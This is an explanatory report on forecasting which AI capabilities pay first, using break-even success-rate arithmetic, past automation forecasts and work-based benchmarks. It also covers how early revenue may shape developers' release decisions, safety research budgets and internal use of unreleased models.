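# Which AI Capabilities Pay First, and What Early Revenue Does to Release Decisions, Safety Research and the Pace of Development

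## What has to be forecast, and why early value matters

An early useful capability is something an artificial intelligence (AI) system does well enough that people pay for it, or save money by using it, before advanced AI exists. Advanced AI means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as a human professional. The best-known example of an early useful capability is writing software. Developers are the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they already earn large sums from such work. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

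Which AI capabilities will make money, and when, matters to more people than investors, because the revenue can change how soon a developer releases its next model, how much it spends on making models safe, and how fast AI as a whole advances. Each of these effects could go in either direction, so a forecast has to cover them as well as the revenue.

### Training, serving and selling a model

A current AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer refines this model, for instance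 by rewarding answers that people prefer or code that works. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developer can lose that money. Anthropic told prospective investors that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed."

Serving means running the finished model to answer requests. Each answer uses computing power, or "compute", and answers reached through many intermediate steps use more. Customers usually interact with a system built around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat window, filters, web access and connections to other software. Forecasters have to distinguish the two because better surrounding software can turn an unsaleable capability into a product without new training.

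Training compute, which includes the compute for research experiments, comes out of the same stock as serving compute, so a chip handling a customer's request is unavailable for experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reported that Anthropic manages its chips as one shared resource for all its work. A developer pays for training before the first sale, and that cost doesn't depend on the number of customers, whereas the cost of serving grows with use.

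*Who Will Make Money on AI?* (Gertz and Kilcrease, 2026) distinguishes four markets: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own internal use. Many business customers pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or images that a model reads and writes (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, 2026). Individuals can instead pay a fixed monthly subscription, so a subscriber who doubles their use costs the seller more to serve but pays nothing extra. Consumer products can also carry advertising or earn a commission on purchases. Governments buy much as businesses do, though some will pay for local control over the data centres and models.

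A company that uses its own model internally bills no one for it, so the value it gains isn't counted as AI revenue. A developer whose model writes code for the next model saves on salaries or finishes its research sooner. An advertising company can use its model to target advertisements better, and a firm whose model picks shares well may prefer trading on its advice to selling access. Gains like these appear later as lower costs or better products.

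Internal use means a developer running its own model on its own work, whether or not the model has been released. Some writers reserve the phrase "internal deployment" for models that nobody outside the company can use, but the broader usage is better for forecasting because released and unreleased models both produce real savings. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also rejects the narrower definition, because a developer may give a publicly available model privileged work, such as AI research or the upkeep of core infrastructure. It calls the withheld models "unreleased" and treats their risks separately.

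### What a model can do, what is on sale, and what changes

Suppose a new model can pass the bar exam. That is a capability, and a test can establish it. But a lawyer's job is not to answer exam questions, as Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out in his slides on AI as "normal technology". Before a law firm gains anything, the developer has to release the model, which means making it available to customers or the public. Then someone has to build a legal research tool on it, and firms have to adopt it. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses this sequence to illustrate the same argument. The firm then has to reorganise: someone must check the output for invented cases, and a firm that bills by the hour has to decide what to charge for work that now takes ten minutes. Legal work becomes cheaper, or hiring changes, only after all these steps.

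Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor build a general account on such gaps. Their 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology describes a long causal chain from capability to social impact, with separate limits on how fast models become products, how fast individuals learn to use them, and how fast organisations and laws adjust. Each stage is measured differently. Benchmarks, which are standard tests, measure capability. Trials can show whether a product makes people faster, surveys show how many people have adopted it, and economic statistics measure the later effects. Much bad forecasting treats a measurement of one stage as if it measured another.

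Gertz and Kilcrease note that an AI system could reshape labour markets by automating enough valuable tasks, even if it still fell short of people in general ability. Conversely, a system that matched people across the board might change little for some time if firms could not put it to use.

AI can also be put to use without being released. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, which gives society many points at which to intervene. This account fits the law firm better than it fits a developer's own research department, where the same company develops and deploys the model and no customer sees it being used. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a company's internal use of a model as affecting which products are later released, and when.

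### Three effects that could run either way

The pressure to release models comes largely from the need to pay bills. Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, but many of its infrastructure costs, such as data centres, are fixed. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* lists this mismatch among the risks in the company's share prospectus. Developers also have little time to earn money from each model. Gertz and Kilcrease observe that within a few months of a release, a rival usually offers something better and a free model of about the same quality appears. If competitors will catch up in six months whatever the developer does, an extra month of safety testing takes away about a sixth of the time in which the model can earn the most, and may lose the developer some customers for good.

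Early income can also relieve the pressure to release quickly, because a developer with a profitable product can pay its staff without rushing out the next one, and it has a reputation to lose. If most of the income comes from businesses and governments, which tend to be more cautious than consumers, reliability becomes a selling point. The most valuable models may also be worth more in-house than on the market. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports arguments on both sides from interviews with researchers. Some thought that the need to raise money and show growth would force developers to sell their best models. Others thought that developers would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, because compute is scarce and selling such models also equips competitors. A developer could also take a middle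 course and sell a smaller model trained on the stronger one's outputs, a technique called distillation.

Safety research is work on getting models to behave as intended, and on finding out when they do not. It needs money, compute and capable models to study, and commercial success can supply all three. Anthropic has long argued that safety research cannot rest on theory alone and requires building advanced models, a position that Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023. However, Bengio and colleagues point out that many of the possible harms fall on third parties, so a developer has less reason to prevent them than society would like. Its product teams also compete with its safety teams for engineers and chips.

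Both arguments can be right because they concern different quantities. The safety share is the fraction of a developer's research resources that goes to safety work. Suppose a developer has a research budget of $100 million and a safety share of 10 percent. If commercial success multiplies the budget by ten while the share falls to 5 percent, spending on safety rises from $10 million to $50 million, and spending on other research rises from $90 million to $950 million. Safety research then has five times as much money but is further behind other research in funding. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the safety problems stay the same size or grow with the models.

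The argument that early revenue speeds up development rests on a reinvestment loop, in which useful models bring in money, the money buys compute and research, and these produce more useful models. Internal use adds a shorter loop, in which the model speeds up research directly without having to earn revenue first. Researchers dispute how far this could go, and in particular whether it would lead to a fast takeoff, where takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating a modest share of cognitive work to automating nearly all of it.

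Early value could also slow AI development. Serving customers takes chips away from experiments, at least until new ones arrive, and building products occupies people who might have done research. A developer may tune its models to whatever sells this year and neglect slower work that would eventually be worth more. Disappointing sales would slow development more than any of these effects, because investors who had expected a return would stop funding the next round of training. Releasing more models to more customers leaves a developer with less compute for research in the short run but more money for it later.

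### The forecast as a chain

It helps to split the forecast into steps and to estimate each one separately. The table follows the law-firm example through them.

| Step | What to estimate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | What the model can do, and how reliably | It finds past cases that bear on a dispute |
| Usefulness | Whether the work costs less than a person's, once somebody has checked and corrected it | A junior lawyer checks the list in less time than it would take to compile one |
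| Revenue | How many customers will pay, how much and how often | Firms pay the maker of the tool, which pays the developer by the token |
| Investment | How much compute and research the money brings | The developer orders more chips, and investors lend against future sales |
| Decisions | What the developer does with its next model and its research budget | It sets a release date and divides the chips among products, general research and safety |

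A forecast can be unlikely as a whole even when every step sounds likely. If each of the four links between the five steps has an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that all four hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. So "the model can do legal research" is weak support for "legal research will pay for the next model", even when nobody doubts the first statement.

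The links do not always operate in order. A developer can use a capability internally to speed up research before it earns any revenue. Investment also often comes before the revenue meant to justify it. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to compute in anticipation of growth, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) calculates that the company's annual revenue must also reach the hundreds of billions to recoup the spending. So a developer's own forecast affects what happens. An optimistic forecast leads it to buy more compute, which speeds up research, but if the forecast is wrong, the developer must still pay for the compute and comes under more pressure to sell.

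A safety funder, such as a foundation that pays for research outside the developers, would use the chain to decide which problems to fund and when. Research takes time, so the grant has to come well before the capability does. The revenue step shows where the funder's money is least needed. If businesses will soon pay for dependable coding systems, developers have their own reasons to make those systems dependable, so a grant does more for a problem that no customer will pay to fix.

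For a regulator, timing is the main difficulty. Rules made early may be useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence leaves the public exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Major legislation takes years, while models improve from month to month. A regulator can use a forecast of which industries will adopt AI first to decide where to start collecting evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist or what they can do. If a capability is forecast to be worth more in-house than on the market, regulators should therefore require disclosure before the developer has decided whether to sell it.

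The developer needs the forecast to decide how much compute to buy. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains that the developer has to book much of its capacity years ahead, before it knows how much customers will use. If it books too much, it pays for idle chips, and if it books too little, it must turn customers away, take chips from research, or rent extra capacity at short notice and at a higher price. A forecast in dollars isn't detailed enough, because two customers who pay the same amount, one by subscription and one by the token, can need very different amounts of compute. The developer therefore has to forecast the quantity of work as well as its price.

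## Predicting which capabilities will pay first

Forecasting which AI capabilities will be useful first works best when it starts from tasks, because a job such as nursing or law includes some tasks that suit AI much better than others. For each task, the forecaster asks whether its features favour AI and how often the AI would have to succeed for using it to save money. The forecaster then considers the size of the wage bill and how easily a model would fit into the way people already work.

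### Features that favour AI

Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress for the funder Open Philanthropy, listed the relevant features in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He mainly wanted to model how fast AI would advance, but his list also helps predict where AI will be strong relative to people.

A task is easier for AI to learn when developers can collect many examples, such as records of people doing the task, and when it resembles pre-training, which for a language model means predicting the next word of a text. Short practice attempts also help. A model can attempt a small programming exercise and get the result within seconds, whereas a company's strategy may take years to succeed or fail. Robots are at a disadvantage because much of their practice takes place in simulations, and what works in a simulation often fails in a real room.

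Other features of a task matter once the model is in use. Computers store a great deal of information and do not get tired or bored, so AI has an advantage over people in tasks that reward memory or constant attention. Davidson also includes tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce. A developer can have a model attempt such a task many times, keep the correct answers and train on them, and a customer can check an answer before relying on it. The last feature is limited harm from errors, which Davidson says driving lacks.

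He doesn't weight the features, and simply counting them can mislead. Driving has plenty of recorded examples and benefits from constant attention, but the harm from one bad error can outweigh both advantages. To tell whether it does, the forecaster has to assign values to success and failure.

### The break-even success rate

The break-even success rate is the share of attempts an AI must get right before using it costs less than using a person. Suppose a person does a task for a cost H. The AI's attempt costs c, and somebody spends v reviewing it. The AI succeeds in a share p of its attempts, the reviewer catches every failure, and a person redoes the failed tasks from scratch at the full cost H. Using the AI then costs, on average,

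c + v + (1 − p)H

per task. AI pays when this is less than H, which simplifies to

c + v < pH, or p > (c + v) / H.

If the person costs $80, the review $20 and the AI $2, then p must exceed 22/80, or 27.5%. An AI that fails more than two-thirds of the time can still save money, as long as the reviewer catches the failures. The threshold depends mostly on the cost of the review. Making the AI free would lower it only to 25%, while halving the review cost would lower it to 15%. If the review cost $60, the AI would have to succeed more than 77.5% of the time.

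Reviewers also miss things. Let s be the share of failures that slip through and L the loss from each one. The average failure now costs (1 − s)H + sL, and the condition becomes

p > 1 − (H − c − v) / [(1 − s)H + sL].

If 10% of failures go undetected and cost $2,000 each, the average failure costs $272 instead of $80, and the break-even success rate rises from 27.5% to about 79%. A forecaster who knows the AI's exact price but has only guessed at s and L therefore knows little about whether the AI will pay.

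H should also include the cost of human mistakes. Suppose one in fifty tasks done by people contains an unnoticed $2,000 mistake. Human work then costs $120 per task, and the AI's threshold falls from 79% to about 68%. The threshold is also lower when a person can repair a failed attempt for less than the cost of starting again.

On the same figures, skipping review is cheaper only when p is above about 98.8%. Without a reviewer every failure gets through, so the cost per task is 2 + 2,000(1 − p) dollars, compared with 22 + 272(1 − p) with review. Between 79% and 98.8% the firm saves money but still needs a person to review every task. Above 98.8% it no longer needs a reviewer, and an improvement from 98.8% to 99.9% cuts the cost per task from about $25 to $4. So a capability can bring modest savings for years and then become far more valuable after an improvement that looks tiny on a test.

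### Wage bill and fit

The size of a market depends on how many times a task is done as well as the saving each time. Saving $1 on a task people do a billion times a year is worth $1 billion, 20 times as much as saving $50 on a task they do a million times. The developer collects only part of that saving. In the simple version of the rule, a customer would pay at most pH − v per attempt, which is $28 at a success rate of 60% and $52 at 90%. Competition between developers usually pushes the price lower.

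The comparison with wages leaves out demand for work that nobody would have been hired to do. For example, someone who reads a foreign news site through machine translation would never have hired a translator, but may still pay a little for the service. For such uses, the forecaster has to estimate what the result is worth to the user.

Even a large saving may come late if the task is hard to separate from the rest of a job. Davidson points out that one person often does all the parts of a job and carries context from one part to the next, which makes it hard to automate just a fifth of the tasks. Firms can reorganize the work to suit a machine, but he notes that this typically takes decades. The capabilities that pay first therefore tend to replace steps that workers already hand off as self-contained tasks, such as translating a document or resolving a bug report.

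### Applying the rule to six capabilities

The table applies the longer formula to one task of each kind. All the costs are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Task | Person (H) | AI (c) | Review (v) | Failures missed (s) | Loss from each (L) | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a software bug | $80 | $2 | $10 | 5% | $1,000 | 46% |
| Answer a customer's query | $6 | $0.50 | $0 | 10% | $50 | 47% |
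| Translate a few pages | $40 | $1 | $15 | 10% | $100 | 48% |
| Write up a medical consultation | $20 | $1 | $5 | 10% | $1,000 | 88% |
| Drive a passenger across town | $15 | $5 | $0 | 100% | $50,000 | 99.98% |
| Carry out a small research project | $20,000 | $500 | $10,000 | 30% | $50,000 | 67% |

Coding has nearly every feature on Davidson's list. Programmers have published huge amounts of code, a computer can test new code within seconds, and a team can usually undo a bad change before customers notice. Programmers are also well paid, and they already submit small changes for colleagues to approve. The main weakness is that tests catch only the faults somebody thought to test for. A security hole might cost far more than the $1,000 in the table, so AI should pay sooner for routine changes than for code that protects money or personal data.

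In customer support, customers do much of the reviewing when they complain or ask for a person. The saving on each query is small, but large companies handle a great many queries. The risk is a wrong answer that the customer believes, such as a promise of a refund the company does not owe. An AI that explains how to reset a password should therefore earn money sooner than one that settles disputes.

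Translation is close to what language models learn in pre-training, but checking a translation takes a bilingual reader and a good share of the time that translating would. The market should therefore divide by how serious an error would be, with machines working alone on text such as hotel reviews and people checking their work on documents such as contracts.

An AI system can draft clinical notes from a recording of a consultation, and the doctor who was in the room can check the draft quickly, but a wrong dose that slips through may harm a patient. The estimated break-even success rate is very sensitive to the assumed loss from each missed error, falling from 88% to 63% if that loss is $200 instead of $1,000. It also helps that doctors can correct one line without rewriting the whole note. On balance, clinical notes should pay early, well before diagnosis does.

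Driving fails the test for a long time because a person can't wait until the car has made a turn to review it. A safety driver who watches the road costs about as much as an ordinary driver, so v is close to H and there is nothing left to save. Even if the average loss were $10,000 instead of $50,000, a driverless taxi would have to complete 99.9% of trips without a loss. Waymo's cars could complete chosen demonstration routes in 2010, but the company needed at least another decade to remove the safety driver. In the meantime carmakers could sell driver assistance, which makes the trip easier for a driver who is there anyway.

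The table makes original research look more promising than it is, because the break-even rate of 67% has to be compared with the model's success rate, which may be far lower. Examples of real discoveries are scarce, and projects take months. Mathematics and parts of computer science should pay well before medicine, because a computer can verify a formal proof or time a faster algorithm, while testing a claim about a new drug takes a laboratory and patients. A discovery can be worth much more than the researcher's salary, so a developer may use AI for research at success rates that would not justify replacing a member of staff.

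### How past predictions fared

The best-known earlier forecast predicted that different work would be automated first. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated the chance that computers could take over each of 702 American occupations. Together with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict those labels from nine ratings of what a job demands, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion. The ratings represented three abilities in which they expected people to keep an advantage: handling objects in cluttered places, creativity and social intelligence. Finally, they used the classifier to estimate the probability of automation for all 702 occupations.

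The classifier reproduced the hand labels well, scoring almost 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The labels were therefore consistent with the ratings, but they could still be wrong about the future.

Frey and Osborne put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two", and suggested reading their probabilities as a rough timeline. They expected the first wave to replace most workers in transport and logistics, along with the bulk of office staff and production workers. They gave telemarketers a 99% chance of automation, taxi drivers and medical transcriptionists 89%, and heavy-truck drivers 79%. The chance was 55% for customer service representatives, 48% for computer programmers, 38% for translators and 4.2% for applications software developers.

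Medical transcription and paperwork were good choices. But writing software became the best-known early use of AI, while most truck drivers were still driving in 2026. The decade or two is not over, so many drivers may yet be replaced, but the predicted order was wrong. One reason is that the hand labels were based on whether people could specify a job's tasks well enough for a machine to do them. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating creative work was stating human values clearly enough to program them. Language models got around this by learning from what people had already written, so nobody had to define a good paragraph. Frey and Osborne did hint at this by predicting that algorithms would eventually write better programs than people.

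AI researchers made a similar mistake. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey covered 32 milestones and counted each as feasible once a well-funded laboratory could reach it within a year if it chose to. The median forecasts were 5.6 years for folding laundry as well as a shop worker, 7.8 for transcribing speech, 8 for translating as well as a fluent amateur, 8.2 for both telephone banking and writing simple Python programs, 9.6 for high-school essays, and 43.4 for publishable mathematics. For whole jobs, respondents expected AI to be able to drive trucks within about 10 to 13 years, but to do AI research only after 80 to 124, depending on where they had studied.

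Levermore (2023) scored these forecasts six and a half years later. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, while the researchers had expected about 9 by then. He also calculated their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, counted as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. When Levermore randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers knew something about the order.

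The 2016 forecasts were about right on average, but they ranked some capabilities in the wrong order, which matters commercially. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* also praised the forecasts, because six milestones had come earlier than the experts' dates and six later. Levermore found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, and robotics and game playing more slowly. He counted the Python and transcription milestones as met, and laundry folding as unmet. An investor who had trusted the experts' ranking would have bought into laundry robots before coding assistants.

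The good score may also have been partly luck. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* objected that in the next survey, in 2022, experts still placed several milestones five years away, but ChatGPT met some of them within months.

In late 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, AI researchers still expected AI to automate mathematics later than manual trades. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The respondents' median estimates were 17 years until AI could install the wiring in a new house, 22 until it could prove theorems fit for top journals, and 27 until it could solve a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. One of those, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved using AI in November 2026, about 24 years ahead of the estimate. When asked which occupation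 would be among the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in the "computer and mathematical" category.

The forecasts for whole jobs had at least moved in the right direction. In the published version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) reported that the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons were later than in the 2016 forecasts, and the date for AI researchers was earlier.

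The wording of a question can shift such dates by decades. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the same point was 34 years away. Forecasters should therefore rely on these surveys more for the order in which capabilities will arrive than for the dates, and should compare answers only when the questions took the same form.

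More recent forecasts have tended to underestimate how quickly AI would improve at coding. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the problems on a hard programming test by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one quarterly set of the test's problems. Forecasts that are accurate on benchmarks can also be wrong about revenue. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

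Eloundou and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, came closer to predicting the order in which capabilities began to pay. They assessed about 19,000 work tasks and called a task exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs to do it, with no loss of quality. Their main measure gave half weight to tasks that needed extra software built around the model. Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the tasks.

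This test is stricter than breaking even. In the $80 example, the person's remaining time is worth v + (1 − p)H, which is at most half of H only if the AI succeeds at least 75% of the time. An AI that succeeds 50% of the time would fail the exposure test but would still save the firm $18 per task if the reviewer caught every failure.

Human raters put translators, writers and survey researchers near the top for exposure, and GPT-4 put mathematicians at the top. Jobs that rely on programming and writing were more exposed, and jobs that rely on science and critical thinking were less exposed. Manual work had almost no exposure. After controlling for other measures, the scores had a slight negative correlation with Frey and Osborne's.

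| Work | Frey and Osborne: chance of automation | 2016 survey: median years until feasible | Eloundou and colleagues: share of tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 38% | 8 | 82% |
| Writing | 3.8% | 33 (a bestseller) | 83% |
| Mathematics | 4.7% | 43 (publishable theorems) | 100% (GPT-4's rating) |
| Programming | 48% (programmers), 4.2% (application developers) | 8 (simple algorithms) | 97% (blockchain engineers, GPT-4's rating) |
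| Truck driving | 79% | 10 to 13 | Low, like other manual work |

Eloundou and colleagues had an easier job than the others because they could try GPT-4 before making their ratings. But they left out much of what decides whether using AI for a task pays. They did not estimate the cost of missed errors, and their raters often lacked experience of the jobs they were rating. They also weighted the tasks in each job about equally, regardless of importance, which gave barbers a surprisingly high score.

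Their figures are still useful for estimating the wage bill. Dishwashers and others in jobs needing the least preparation had a median income of about $30,000, and 6% of their tasks were exposed to language models. For jobs that usually need a bachelor's degree, such as graphic design, the figures were about $77,000 and 47%. If every task takes an equal share of working time, employers spend about $1,800 a year per worker on exposed tasks in the first group and $36,000 in the second, twenty times as much.

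### Why physical work lagged

Frey and Osborne's list of bottlenecks explains much of the delay. Robots had trouble recognising objects in cluttered spaces, gripping irregular shapes and recovering after dropping something. A method that worked once often failed over thousands of slightly different repetitions. Homes were especially difficult because nobody had designed them for machines. The forecast wrongly assumed that firms could avoid these problems in enough jobs by simplifying the work. Amazon did simplify the work in its warehouses, by putting bar-code stickers on the floor that robots read to find their position, and builders can assemble parts of a house in a factory. But trucks on public roads have to handle whatever conditions they meet.

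A difference in available data widened the gap. People had already put an enormous amount of text and code online, where it was free to collect, but there was no similar store of data on the forces and movements involved in folding a shirt. A robot also gathers experience in real time, and its mistakes can break things.

The break-even rule adds the plainer reason that a robot is expensive before it does any work. Frey and Osborne put the price of an industrial robot with good vision and dexterity at $100,000 to $150,000. At the lower price, spread over five years at 2,000 working hours a year, the robot costs $10 an hour before power and repairs. A worker on $30,000 a year costs about $15 an hour, so the robot would have to do at least two-thirds of the work correctly to break even, without counting the cost of review. The AI in the $80 example needs to do only 2.5% correctly to cover its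 price. Cheaper robots or longer shifts would narrow the difference, and Frey and Osborne expected prices to halve within a decade. But a robot maker has to build a machine for every sale, while software can be sold to another customer without putting a new machine on their premises.

### Why the order of arrival matters

The order in which capabilities start to pay affects more than who earns money first. *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that early changes determine who has power, which tools people have and how they think about AI by the time advanced AI arrives. It illustrates this with three possible paths.

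On the first path, AI changes little until it can automate AI research, and then improves itself so fast that the world faces systems far beyond human ability. Governments and companies would still be much as they are today, so Forethought would prioritise preparing to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown. On the second path, AI agents first spread through the economy. Society learns to manage them by trial and error, but many people lose their jobs, and different groups may hold power by the time advanced AI appears. On the third, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. If those systems are trustworthy, large-scale agreements that look hopeless now might become practical, but untrustworthy assistants may mislead the people who depend on them.

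Forethought does not find it very convincing that the earlier changes are a distraction for people who think advanced AI matters most. It considers two arguments for that view. One is that progress will be too fast for earlier systems to change much, and the other is that preparing for sudden progress has the most influence because few others are doing it. Forethought replies that technology rarely advances in one large jump and that existing models already seem close to what some of these changes need.

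Davidson's work gives some support to each side. If firms need decades to reorganise and AI goes from modest to nearly complete ability in a few years, there will be little time for partial automation. But he estimated only about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity before it added $3 trillion a year to the world economy. On that estimate, large economic effects will probably come first, though a 15% chance that they won't is too high to ignore.

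Forethought also thinks that people can change the order by investing in some technologies before others, and that they have a special reason to work on the early changes, because later researchers, with more capable AI to help them, can work on the later ones. Working on the early changes first requires knowing which they will be. The record of Frey and Osborne and the expert surveys is a reason for caution about that, so a plan that helps on several paths is safer than one that depends on a particular path.

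Forethought suggests predicting the sequence from the technical requirements of each change, the investment and opposition it attracts, how quickly people could adopt it, and whether one technology implies another. The break-even rule covers only some of these factors. Customers will pay for a coding assistant that saves them $50 a task, but a tool that helps rival governments verify an agreement may have hardly any customers, even if it would be valuable to have early. Funders will probably have to pay for such tools if they want them to arrive before the most dangerous systems.

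## Testing whether a capability is useful yet

To apply the break-even rule, forecasters need to know how often the AI succeeds and how much it costs to check its work. Both numbers are hard to guess, but forecasters can estimate them before any revenue appears by using tests built from paid work, measures of the length of tasks a model can finish, and trials that compare people doing their jobs with and without AI. The results often seem to conflict. In 2025, leading models matched professionals on nearly half of the tasks in one test but completed 2.5% of the projects in another, and a trial found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers.

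### Tests built from paid work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. The model receives a request, often with files, and must produce a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. For 220 of the tasks, other members of the same occupation compared the model's work with a person's without being told which was which.

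*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, including architectural plans, animated advertisements and video games. Most came from freelancers who had already done them for clients. Three evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least equal to the freelancer's.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tests whether a project's maintainers would accept, or "merge", an AI's change into the shared code. For *Introducing FrontierCode* (2026), Lu, Pan and colleagues had the maintainers of 36 open-source projects write tasks and list what would make them refuse a change. A change that breaks any of these requirements scores zero, and the rest are scored for quality. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines of code on average.

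Scores on all three tests have risen quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports the best GDPval result as of February 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists November results for the other two.

| Test | Average time for a person | What counts as success | First result | 2026 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Experts rate the AI's work as better than a professional's, or as good | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
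| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A reasonable client would accept the work | 2.5% (Manus) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| FrontierCode | Not given | The change meets every requirement for merging, with extra credit for quality | 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks (Claude Opus 4.8) | 49.1% on version 2.0 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

GDPval's cost figures show how much of an apparent saving goes on review. GPT-5 did the average task for about 76 cents, while a professional cost $361, so the model was 474 times cheaper. But an expert needed 109 minutes, worth $86, to judge each result, and the model succeeded only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the failures, the average task costs 0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $307, a saving of 15%. The older GPT-4o was more than 5,000 times cheaper than a professional, but using it would have raised the cost of the work by about 11%. It succeeded on 12.5% of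 tasks and needed to succeed on 24% to break even.

If the newer model succeeded on 74% of tasks and review cost the same, the average task would cost about $180, half of what the professional costs, ignoring the price of the model. Even a perfect model could save only about three-quarters of the professional's cost if someone still had to spend $86 on checking. The cost of checking should fall with practice, since the 109-minute review time comes from experts who were grading a task for the first time.

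The calculation leaves out the cost of serious mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. These failures occurred in about one task in 55. If a reviewer missed a tenth of them and each missed failure cost $20,000, the expected loss would be $37 per task, two-thirds of the $54 that GPT-5 saved.

The Remote Labor Index raises a different problem, because its main score counts every project equally, whatever the client paid. The best agent in the first round completed 2.5% of the projects, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of the total value, $1,720 out of about $144,000. The AI's own costs are also larger than in GDPval. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, with a budget of up to $150 per project. The average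 project cost about $630, so a 15.8% success rate is worth about $100 per attempt, which is less than the AI costs if it uses the whole budget. At the same AI cost, a 41.3% success rate is worth $260 and leaves $110 for review. On the median project, which cost $200, a 41.3% success rate is worth only about $83, which doesn't cover the $150 spent on the AI.

A model is much more useful to customers who know in advance which projects it will complete successfully. Mazeika and colleagues found that the early successes were mostly in audio editing, image creation, report writing and code for interactive charts. A model that succeeds on a random 16% of projects is hard to sell, but one that dependably handles a sixth of the categories could take over only that work.

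Some of the rise in scores came from better software around the models. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had an hour for each project and few of the relevant programs. The Center for AI Safety later allowed 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and had a second agent criticise the first one's work until the second approved it. A forecaster should check whether the product on sale includes anything similar.

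Scores also depend on who does the grading. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models. It gave newer models much higher scores than people did, 17.9% instead of 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% instead of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so automated grades can show which model is ahead. But judging the work requires opening it in professional software, which the judge did poorly. GPT-5.5, for example, submitted a 3D model and an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D model would see that the two didn't match.

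### Code that passes its tests but stays out of the project

Programming shows most clearly how a correct answer can still be unusable. In SWE-bench Verified, long the standard coding test, a model tries to fix real bugs and automatic tests check the result. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers review changes that passed. METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. On that basis, a score of 60% means about 30% of first attempts are ready to use. The agents could not revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so the eventual share could be higher.

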